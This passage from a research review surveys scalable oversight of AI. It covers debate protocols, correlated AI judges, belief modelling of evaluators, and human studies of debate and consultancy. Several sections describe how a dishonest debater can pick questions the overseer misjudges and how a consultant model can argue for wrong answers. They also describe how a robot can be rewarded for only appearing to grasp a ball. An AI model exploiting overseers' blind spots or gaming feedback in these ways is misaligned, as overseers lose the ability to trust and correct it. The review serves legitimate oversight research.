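Li, Xun and colleagues removed some of these limits with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). At each level, Alice splits the current claim into parts and says which are true. From her answers alone, Bob calculates *ρ*, the conclusion's sensitivity to errors. If *ρ* is above an agreed threshold, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the parts at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there until it reaches a leaf, where the overseer decides.

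Take the conclusion that needs five true claims out of ten, where Alice says that eight are true. If the conclusion is false, at most four can be true, so at least four of her eight must be false. Bob picks at random from the eight and has at least an even chance of hitting a false one, even if he has no idea which they are. If every split in the tree is like this, he reaches a false leaf after six levels with a probability of at least (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. In general, if Alice's original answer is false,

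**probability that Alice loses ≥ 1 ÷ *ρ*ᵈ**

An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, provided that she can answer every claim in it. The overseer can therefore repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. For the tree with ten branches at each of six levels, the number of repetitions depends heavily on how much room for error Alice's argument leaves:

| What each claim needs | *ρ* | Minimum chance of exposing a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 99 per cent chance |
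|---|---|---|---|
| Five true parts, and Alice says eight are true | 2 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| Five true parts, and Alice says six are true | 3 | 1 in 729 | 3,355 |
| Ten true parts, and Alice says all ten are true | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

The email count belongs in the last row, because a single wrong count makes the total wrong. In that case, choosing at random works less well for Bob than reading every email, and debate helps only if he can find the wrong count himself.

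Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs. Suppose that every split in the best available tree has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. To reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, Bob and the overseer together need a number of leaf judgements *m* such that

**_m_ ≥ (1 − 2*ε*) *ρ*ᵈ**

For *ρ* = 2, six levels and 99 per cent reliability, the minimum is 63 judgements, compared with the protocol's 293. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can find out what the overseer would say about a leaf but cannot examine how the overseer reaches that verdict. Li and colleagues think any further progress will require relaxing this assumption. How much their protocol helps in practice depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows yet.

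### Whether the debaters can learn to debate

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) objected in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this research has mostly ignored learning. Debate is supposed to train AI systems, but a proof that a winning strategy exists does not show that a system can learn it. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people by solving the hardest problems in classes such as PSPACE, since every physical computer faces much the same limits. A system that seems to overcome these limits has probably learned something about the cases that occur in the real world, which they suggest is how AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.

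In the model Lechner and colleagues use, the debaters do not know at first how the overseer decides. They answer a series of questions, argue about each answer and see only the overseer's verdict, never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who only wants to win may have no reason to make the arguments that reveal most about how the overseer decides.

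This is a serious problem for debate as a training method. It is less serious for debate as a way of checking an answer, because the earlier theorems still apply once both debaters are competent. But the overseer then needs some reason to think Bob is competent, since if Bob never learned to find flaws, his silence is no evidence that Alice is right.

### The overseer's judgement at the leaves

An overseer can sometimes judge an individual claim without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. An overseer who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is contradicting herself. However, Irving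 and colleagues warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that both debaters may accept a premise the overseer rejects.

All of these methods depend on the overseer being right, or at least right on average, about the claims they judge directly. In amplification, the system learns from whatever the overseer concludes. The theorems about doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate define the correct answer to the original question as the one that follows from the overseer's judgements. If those judgements are false, a debate can reward a false answer even when it works exactly as intended.

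Lechner and colleagues show that, in some cases, debaters trained with a faultless overseer would make only a few mistakes, but each wrong verdict during training can cause several more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate could work when the overseer is wrong about some leaf questions. For example, an overseer who believes that only signed contracts bind would not count any of the million emails as a promise, so Alice would do better to answer zero than to give the correct total.

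## Random errors, systematic errors and protocols that tolerate them

If an overseer's errors at the leaves are random, a vote among several people can remove most of them. Suppose 25 people independently judge a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of

**sum over *k* from 13 to 25 of C(25, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85**

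Here C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 25. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. It means that beliefs only slightly better than chance can support a reliable verdict.

The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each person is right less than half the time. If each person is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 25 people is right about 15 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people about 2 per cent.

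This can happen even to people who are right more often than not. Suppose each person is right 90 per cent of the time about written contracts and 30 per cent of the time about oral ones, and half the questions are of each kind. Each person is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. Taking the majority answer of 25 such people removes almost all the random errors about written contracts, but it makes the systematic errors about oral ones nearly certain. The majority is right less than 2 per cent of the time about oral contracts and about 51 per cent of the time overall.

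### Judges who make the same mistakes

The jury theorem also assumes that the judges err independently. The correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors is 0 if a mistake by one has no bearing on whether the other is mistaken, and 1 if they always err together. If the errors of *n* judges each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a smaller number, called the effective number of judges:

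***n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)**

For 25 judges with *ρ* = 0.7, the effective number of judges is 25 ÷ 17.8, or about 1.4. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.43.

The effect on a majority vote depends on how the correlation arises. In one simple case, all 25 judges give the same answer on 70 per cent of questions and judge independently on the rest. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 67 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.85), compared with 85 per cent for independent judges.

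AI juries often have correlations this high. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. On 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the error correlations were between 0.944 and 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. At the Qwen3 correlations, 25 verdicts from one model are equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model picked the better answer 46.3 per cent of the time on its own and 48.2 per cent as a jury of five, both below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

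Yang and colleagues predicted such results by assuming that the model has a different chance of being right on each question. When *ρ* is high, most of these chances are close to 0 or 1, so a model that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again. These predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine for predictions that assumed independence.

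Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer most of 100 human annotators gave counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the mean correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0 per cent, almost the same as its best member. On two other sets, the panel did worse than its best member.

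All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, so an overseer who treated unanimous answers as nearly certain would have accepted a wrong one about one time in eleven. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not share. But more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

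A panel can still be useful when its judges' votes are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations outperformed every individual judge at checking product labels for online shops, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

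Replacing a good judge with a worse one can even make a panel more accurate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models out of 32. These strong models largely duplicated one another's votes. Swapping at most two members made the panels more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, although the removed models ranked among the top six individually and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower.

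Overseers can do more about a systematic error if they know its direction. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one of the better judges changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. Showing the answers in random order turns this systematic error into a random one, because the bias then favours the correct answer as often as the wrong one. Overseers cannot use randomisation in this way to correct for a false belief they do not know about.

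Correlated evidence causes the same problem as correlated judges. If 100 studies support a drug but all used the same faulty instrument, an overseer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail on difficult research tasks because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Questioning one answerer many times

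An overseer without a panel can put many questions to a single AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when this justifies accepting the system's claim. Suppose that each check lets a false claim pass with a probability of at most *b*. If the claim passes *k* checks, it seems that the risk should shrink to *b*ᵏ, which for *b* = 0.5 and five checks is about 3 per cent. The probability of passing every check is

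**P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given pass 1) × … × P(pass *k*, given all earlier passes)**

This product is guaranteed to be at most *b*ᵏ only if every factor is at most *b*. So the bound *b* must hold after every possible earlier exchange, including those in which the system used its answers to confuse the overseer or steer the next question.

The paper's main example is a conference schedule. An AI system claims that a schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser lists everything that must be true for this to be so, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. In each round the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least *c*, a schedule with a conflict passes a check with a probability of at most

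***b* = 1 − *c*/*J***

With 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9, *b* is 0.991, and it takes 332 checks to reduce the risk to 5 per cent. If the organiser spends half the rounds following up suspicions, the bound still holds for the random half, but the review needs about twice as many rounds.

Now suppose the only conflict is that a speaker called Lee is due to give a talk and sit on a panel at the same time, and the organiser believes these are two different people called Lee. The schedule will pass every check, however many there are. The organiser might still be right on 90 per cent of checks overall, but the value of *c* has to hold for this organiser and this requirement, and here it is zero. The paper therefore does not accept a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks as evidence for the bound.

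A group of organisers can look much more reliable than any one of them is. If one organiser in ten would always confuse the two Lees and the rest never would, a single check of Lee's sessions misses the conflict 10 per cent of the time. Ten checks by the same organiser also miss it 10 per cent of the time, because an organiser who confuses the Lees once will confuse them every time. Ten independent checks would all miss it only one time in ten billion. Asking ten different organisers would therefore help a great deal, unless they all learned about the speakers from the same colleague.

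More checks also create more chances to reject a correct answer. If the AI system responds adequately with a probability of at least *a* each time, the paper's guarantee is only that the overseer accepts a true claim with a probability of at least (*ac*)ᵏ. One example in the paper uses assumed error rates to compare multiplying two matrices directly with making five of Freivalds' random checks. The random checks reduce the maximum risk of accepting a wrong product from 6.2 to 3.3 per cent, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct one also falls, from 94 to 91 per cent. For the 332 checks of the schedule, the guaranteed chance is close to zero, because an organiser who is right 90 per cent of the time will almost certainly make at least one mistake.

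Ordinary questioning has no such bounds. The paper also reports simulations in which Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 freely questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's correct initial answers unchanged and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 4.5. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. Its acceptance there was, if anything, slight evidence against an answer, though the gap between those two rates could be due to chance. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

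### Debaters who choose the question

Picking requirements at random gives the organiser some protection. In a debate, however, the AI systems choose which leaf question the overseer answers, and they may choose one the overseer gets wrong.

Suppose that an overseer misjudges 0.1 per cent of the million emails in the earlier example. A dishonest debater then has 1,000 misjudged emails to choose from. If the question is whether any email promises a refund of more than a million pounds, and none does, Alice can say that one does and name an email in which the overseer mistakes a joke for a promise. Bob cannot refute her by pointing to another email, so Alice wins. If she can always find such an email, the overseer's false-acceptance rate on questions of this kind is 100 per cent, despite an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent on individual emails. Debaters trained to predict human judgements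 would probably become good at finding such emails.

How much damage errors do depends on the question. If the overseer wants to know how many emails contain a binding promise, 1,000 misjudged emails can change the total of 41,207 by at most 1,000, or about 2.4 per cent.

Random errors are easier to deal with, even when they are much more common. Suppose each person is right about any given email only 70 per cent of the time, but their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of 25 such people will be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, whichever email the debaters lead them to. Each person makes 300 times as many mistakes as the overseer with fixed errors, but the group gives a dishonest debater much less to exploit.

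Some safeguards against lying can make even rare random errors a serious problem. Li and colleagues require Alice to win every repeated debate. Under this rule, an overseer with a 0.1 per cent chance of a random error in each debate would reject an honest Alice about 25 per cent of the time over 293 debates. Asking three independent people to judge each disputed leaf and taking the majority answer would reduce this rejection rate to about 0.1 per cent.

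Brown-Cohen and colleagues built random variation into one of their 2023 theorems about doubly-efficient debate. They assume that a person asked a given question says yes with some fixed probability, independently each time. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice works through her argument. Whenever it calls for a human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. The debaters draw the answer at random with that probability. Each supplies part of the random number, so neither can control the result.
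3. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the overseer puts that question to people many times and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough.

In a review of caffeine studies, for example, Alice might say there is a 75 per cent chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects and about three quarters of the raters do find one, Alice wins.

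As with stable arguments, the theorem needs a limit on how sensitive the result is to small errors. If *K* measures this sensitivity, then

**change in the probability of a "yes" verdict ≤ *K* × largest change in the probability of any one judgement**

The honest side then wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate makes the overall verdict as reliable as needed. The number of human judgements is at most a fixed multiple of *K*², however long the argument is. For an argument with a million steps, this saves work only if *K* is far below 1,000, the square root of a million. But *K* can be about a million if the argument fails whenever any one of its million judgements comes out "no".

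The fixed multiple is also large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling a dispute would take about 20 million judgements even for *K* = 1. A version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants.

The theorem holds when people err at random, provided that the argument as a whole would still give the right answer more than two thirds of the time. It does not cover errors that most people share. If 90 per cent of raters wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by saying 90 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this case open, even when people are wrong about only a small or randomly chosen set of questions. A random set would still be dangerous if the debaters could learn which questions were in it.

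A similar sensitivity condition applies to the protocol in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, which uses a single AI system and restores it to an earlier state before each question. The paper's experiments used 50 images of handwritten digits selected to meet the condition, so they do not show how many questions would meet it in practice.

### Letting the critic overrule the overseer

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument that debate can make an AI system safe, assumes "good human input", meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a protocol that needs a weaker assumption. People may be systematically wrong about some questions, and nobody has to know which, as long as there are not too many:

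**probability that the overseer is wrong about a question drawn from *μ* ≤ *ε***

Here *μ* is a probability distribution over questions, which specifies how often each one comes up, and *ε* is a small number such as 0.001.

Before Alice defends a statement, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction *ε* of the questions drawn from *μ*. The debate then runs as usual, except that whenever it reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the overseer's answer with any answer he likes.

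If Alice's statement is false, an honest Bob can replace all of the overseer's wrong answers with correct ones, so Alice loses as she would with a faultless overseer. If her statement is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on a fraction *ε* of the questions.

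The emails show what this costs. Suppose that 41,207 of the million emails contain a binding promise, that every email is equally likely under *μ*, and that *ε* is 0.001, so Bob can overrule the overseer on 1,000 emails:

| Alice's claim about the number of promises | Overseer's errors | Overseer's count | Lowest count Bob can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 42,000 (false) | Counts 1,000 emails that are not promises | 42,207 | 41,207 | Alice loses |
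| More than 41,000 (true) | None | 41,207 | 40,207 | Alice loses |
| More than 40,000 (true) | None | 41,207 | 40,207 | Alice wins |
| More than 40,000 (true) | Misses 1,000 promises | 40,207 | 39,207 | Alice loses |

The protocol rejects the false claim that the overseer would have accepted, but it also rejects true claims that have too little margin. As the last row shows, Bob's interference can add to the overseer's own mistakes, so a true claim may have to withstand an error rate of up to 2*ε*. Claims that depend on a single email have no margin. If exactly one email promises a refund of more than a million pounds, Bob can overrule the overseer on that email and win. The protocol therefore lowers the false-acceptance rate, but it also lowers the true-acceptance rate, sometimes by a lot.

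Irving also notes that a rule covering every possible question would be far too long for Bob to write down. Instead, the overseer could use cross-examination, asking a copy of Bob, called Cliff, whether Bob may overrule a given answer. The overseer saves Cliff before the debate starts and resets him after each question. To check whether Cliff marks too many questions, the overseer can ask him about random ones from *μ*. However, Cliff would need to have worked out in advance where people go wrong, which could be very hard. The result for unlimited computing power also does not carry over directly to real systems, since they can mark only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

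A bigger difficulty is the choice of *μ*. It could describe the questions people normally receive, or the questions that reach them once the debaters have learned to play well, which may be very different. If an overseer is wrong about only 0.1 per cent of normal questions, but half the questions in debates come from that 0.1 per cent, the overseer will be wrong about half of what the debaters ask. Researchers could define *μ* using the questions they observe trained debaters asking. But they would still need a reason to believe that people are wrong about at most a fraction *ε* of those questions, which may be unlike any that people have been tested on.

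Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a related objection in the comments under the post. He asked how anyone could set *ε* by experiment when there are often no correct answers to compare people's judgements with. The discussion also covers a version of the protocol in which an infallible source, instead of a person, answers questions about whether computer programs eventually stop. If Alice and Bob are debating whether one particular program stops, Bob can overrule every answer that bears on it, because these answers concern a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice can then win only by proving her case without help. This assumes that Bob chooses his rule after he hears the topic of the debate. If he does, the same problem arises with human overseers. Questions about one company's emails make up far less than 0.1 per cent of all the questions people answer, so with a broad enough *μ* Bob could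 overrule the overseer on every one of them.

The replies suggest two ways to set *ε*. Larger teams with more expertise and time could answer a sample of the questions again to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This would catch mistakes from haste or ignorance, but not those that the experts share. Alternatively, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This second method "isn't amazing", according to the reply. It sets *ε* by how much caution still allows useful work, and gives developers no reason to think that people's actual error rate is below *ε*.

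### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Irving's protocol works without information about where people go wrong, but it tolerates errors in only a small fraction of their judgements. Someone who knows what those people believe may be able to learn from judgements that are wrong much more often. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling an evaluator's beliefs and using them to reinterpret the evaluator's feedback.

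In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Ordinary training rewards the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could conclude that they value grasping, and reward that instead.

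Lang and Forré assume that people evaluate behaviour by its features, and that each feature adds to or subtracts from the score in proportion to how much of it is present:

**evaluator's score = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its value to the evaluator)**

**correct score = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value to the evaluator)**

Both scores use the same values. If we know what the evaluator believed about each example, we can work out those values from the evaluator's scores, then apply them to the features each example actually has.

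One of their examples concerns an evaluator who misses a security hole in a program. In a simplified version, the evaluator cares about whether a program does its task, whether it is simple and whether it has a security hole, and scores three programs:

| Program | What the evaluator believes | Score | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does its task | 3 | Does its task but has a security hole |
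| B | Does its task and is simple | 4 | As believed |
| C | Does its task but has a security hole | −2 | As believed |

The score for A shows that doing the task is worth 3 to the evaluator, because that is the only feature the evaluator thinks A has. Comparing A with B shows that simplicity is worth 1, and comparing A with C shows that a security hole is worth −5. Because A also has a security hole, its correct score is 3 − 5 = −2, the same as for C. The evaluator was wrong about A, but the feedback contained enough information to correct the mistake.

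Without program C, this would not have worked. The scores for A and B are compatible with any value for security holes, including a positive one, so a system trained on them might learn to add holes. Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity, and prove that it equals

**Amb = Λ(ker(*E*) ∩ *V*)**

Here *V* is the set of values the evaluator might have, given what we know in advance. The function *E* maps values to the evaluator's scores, and Λ maps them to the correct scores. The kernel of *E*, ker(*E*), contains every change in values that leaves all the evaluator's scores the same. The ambiguity therefore consists of the differences in the correct scores that no feedback from this evaluator could reveal. With only programs A and B, it includes any change in the value of security holes, but adding C removes the ambiguity.

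Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity by making *V* smaller. In another of their examples, a child judges stories, and we already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. We can then infer how much the child likes scary stories from the child's reactions to moral lessons, even if none of the stories was scary.

The evaluator only needs to notice security holes some of the time, provided that we know when they have noticed one. But the method cannot recover the value of something that the evaluator never believes is present, unless prior knowledge supplies the missing information. An overseer who has never heard of a certain kind of fraud will not object to it in any example, so we cannot learn from the feedback how bad they would think it was.

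In practice, nobody has a complete list of what an evaluator believes, or even of the features the evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré therefore introduce "belief model covering". One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of evaluator's scores and correct scores that the other can produce. Suppose the evaluator has a single concept of a security hole, but the developer's model distinguishes holes that leak data from holes that let intruders take control. The developer's model covers the evaluator's, because giving both kinds of hole the same value produces the same scores. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the feedback will produce the correct scores. The developer then does not need to know the evaluator's real belief model.

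A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. If the evaluator has only noticed holes that leak data, the developer's model does not determine how to treat the other kind, although the evaluator's model would treat both kinds alike. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the truth but needs a wider range of feedback.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a capable AI system. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in such systems' internal activity, so this activity could stand in for the features that are really present. To represent what the evaluator believes, one could imitate the evaluator by prompting the same system to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable version. One would then find the values that best predict the evaluator's scores from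 the imitation's internal activity, and apply them to the full system's internal activity.

They call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. A system told to answer like a person may still represent the truth internally, as some research on detecting lies by AI systems suggests. An earlier version of the system may have different blind spots from people. Errors in the imitation would undermine the correction. For example, if the imitated beliefs included the security hole in program A but the evaluator had missed it, the method would treat the evaluator's score of 3 as approval of a program with a hole.

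## Experiments on overseers with wrong or missing beliefs

To test a method of oversight on people, researchers need questions that those people cannot answer but somebody else can. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" an AI system between two groups. The system is better at answering questions on the subject than the non-experts who oversee it, but worse than the experts who check their work at the end. The non-experts are not allowed help from the experts, so they are in roughly the position of people overseeing a system that is more capable than anyone.

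Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys instead of experts. People chatted with a language model while answering 100 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or 100 questions about short stories. The stories were about 5,000 words long and people had only five minutes for each question, so they had to learn most of the plot from the model. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

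Only ten people took part in Bowman and colleagues' study, five for each task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better unaided than the others, and better than the model. One of the two scored 84 per cent on the exam questions, while the rest of that group averaged 57 per cent. The exclusions make sense because sandwiching requires overseers who know less than the system, but each result comes from just four people.

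### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person never judges the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. Guessing the other 60 would add about 15 right answers, for a total of about 55. The model gets 65 of the 100 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model's answers to the other 60, they get 40 + 39 = 79 right.

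This advantage disappears as models learn more. If the model also answered those 40 questions correctly, and still had 65 right in total, an overseer who copied its answers to the other 60 would also get 65 right.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2022 conversations and found signs of this strategy. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication the difference was larger, 3.6 against 5.8. If people had been exposing the model's mistakes by cross-examining it, one might expect longer conversations to have ended better. The pattern is only suggestive, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. On the short stories, conversation length made no difference, so the success there may have had another cause.

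Recchia and colleagues then ran a study in which people would know few of the answers themselves. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be right. They then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and answered again. The model's own answers, collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

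Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting its answers. They rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, but also about 100 of its 576 right ones, so when they disagreed with the model, it was right more often than they were.

By these counts, people accepted about 82 per cent of the model's right answers and 62.5 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, their acceptance raised the probability that an answer was right only from 75 to about 80 per cent.

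Half of the participants also read two arguments by a language model before the chat, one for each option. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, not clearly different from the others' 69 per cent. But those who read the arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, and moved less towards its answers in general. With the average shift, someone who began undecided would end the chat 74 per cent sure of the model's answer if they had read the arguments, and 83 per cent sure if they had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on wrong answers, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

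They also read the 72 conversations in which people had rejected a wrong answer. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, people drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose false statements are all consistent with one another.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

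People in the first study spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers internet access and about 20 minutes for each of 48 questions on similar subjects. The freelancers stated their confidence in each option before seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, after reading them, and after doing their research. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time.

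The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The same was true of the 39 people who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming them can make the whole answer look more reliable. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two differed only in the verb, so a reader could confirm GPT-4's claims about every other word without learning anything about which was right.

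Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, such as the meanings of the two verbs. The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the rest. GPT-4, the system under review, had written the lists, so it was also choosing the leaf questions. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

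Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and were also right 73 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because this group was small and Recchia and colleagues did not choose it at random. Still, accuracy was about the same for GPT-4 alone, research alone and the two together.

People might have got more from their research if they had done it before seeing GPT-4's answer. If the two sources were right 73 and 75 per cent of the time and made errors independently, they would agree on about 62 per cent of the questions, and 89 per cent of the agreed answers would be right. The real accuracy of the agreed answers would probably be lower, because hard questions are likely to mislead both sources.

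### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many more people have strong beliefs than on Lojban. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

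In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it, which was right about half the time. In both cases the AI systems cited sources and people could question them. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these results:

| Judges and method | Right before | Right after |
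|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about 7 points from their starting accuracy. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy but raised that of sceptical judges.

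When the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, mainstream judges abandoned the right answer in about 61 per cent of sessions, compared with 39 per cent for sceptical judges. People who trust scientific authorities may also be more willing to trust an adviser who cites papers, though the study did not test this.

The sceptical judges started only a few points less accurate than the other judges, so they were not simply people who began wrong. A person's general view of the pandemic does not determine whether they judge most specific claims correctly. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks protect people might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

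Across all the consultancy sessions, people ended up with the consultant's answer about 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. These rates are almost the same as in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, although the topics, AI systems and participants were different.

They may also explain why that study found it so hard to improve on deference. If people responded the same way to a consultant who was right 75 per cent of the time, they would judge about 72 per cent of claims correctly, slightly more than the 70 per cent they reached after debate. By this estimate, debate does better than a single consultant only when the consultant is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that chose which answer to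 defend.

### Weak beliefs about little-known technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, including mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first stated their beliefs, for instance about whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

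The false statement always fitted the false general belief, so people who held that belief would tend to choose that statement. Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of the participants held the false belief (the "erroneous" group) and half held the true one (the "grounded" group).

In the main experiment, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant increase. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single copy, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

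There is stronger evidence that people improved than that they ended up accurate. A group guessing by coin toss would match or beat the final score of 57.6 per cent about one time in eleven. Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent correct, so they were still wrong more often than right after the debate. With only 45 people in this group, its improvement is not statistically significant on its own.

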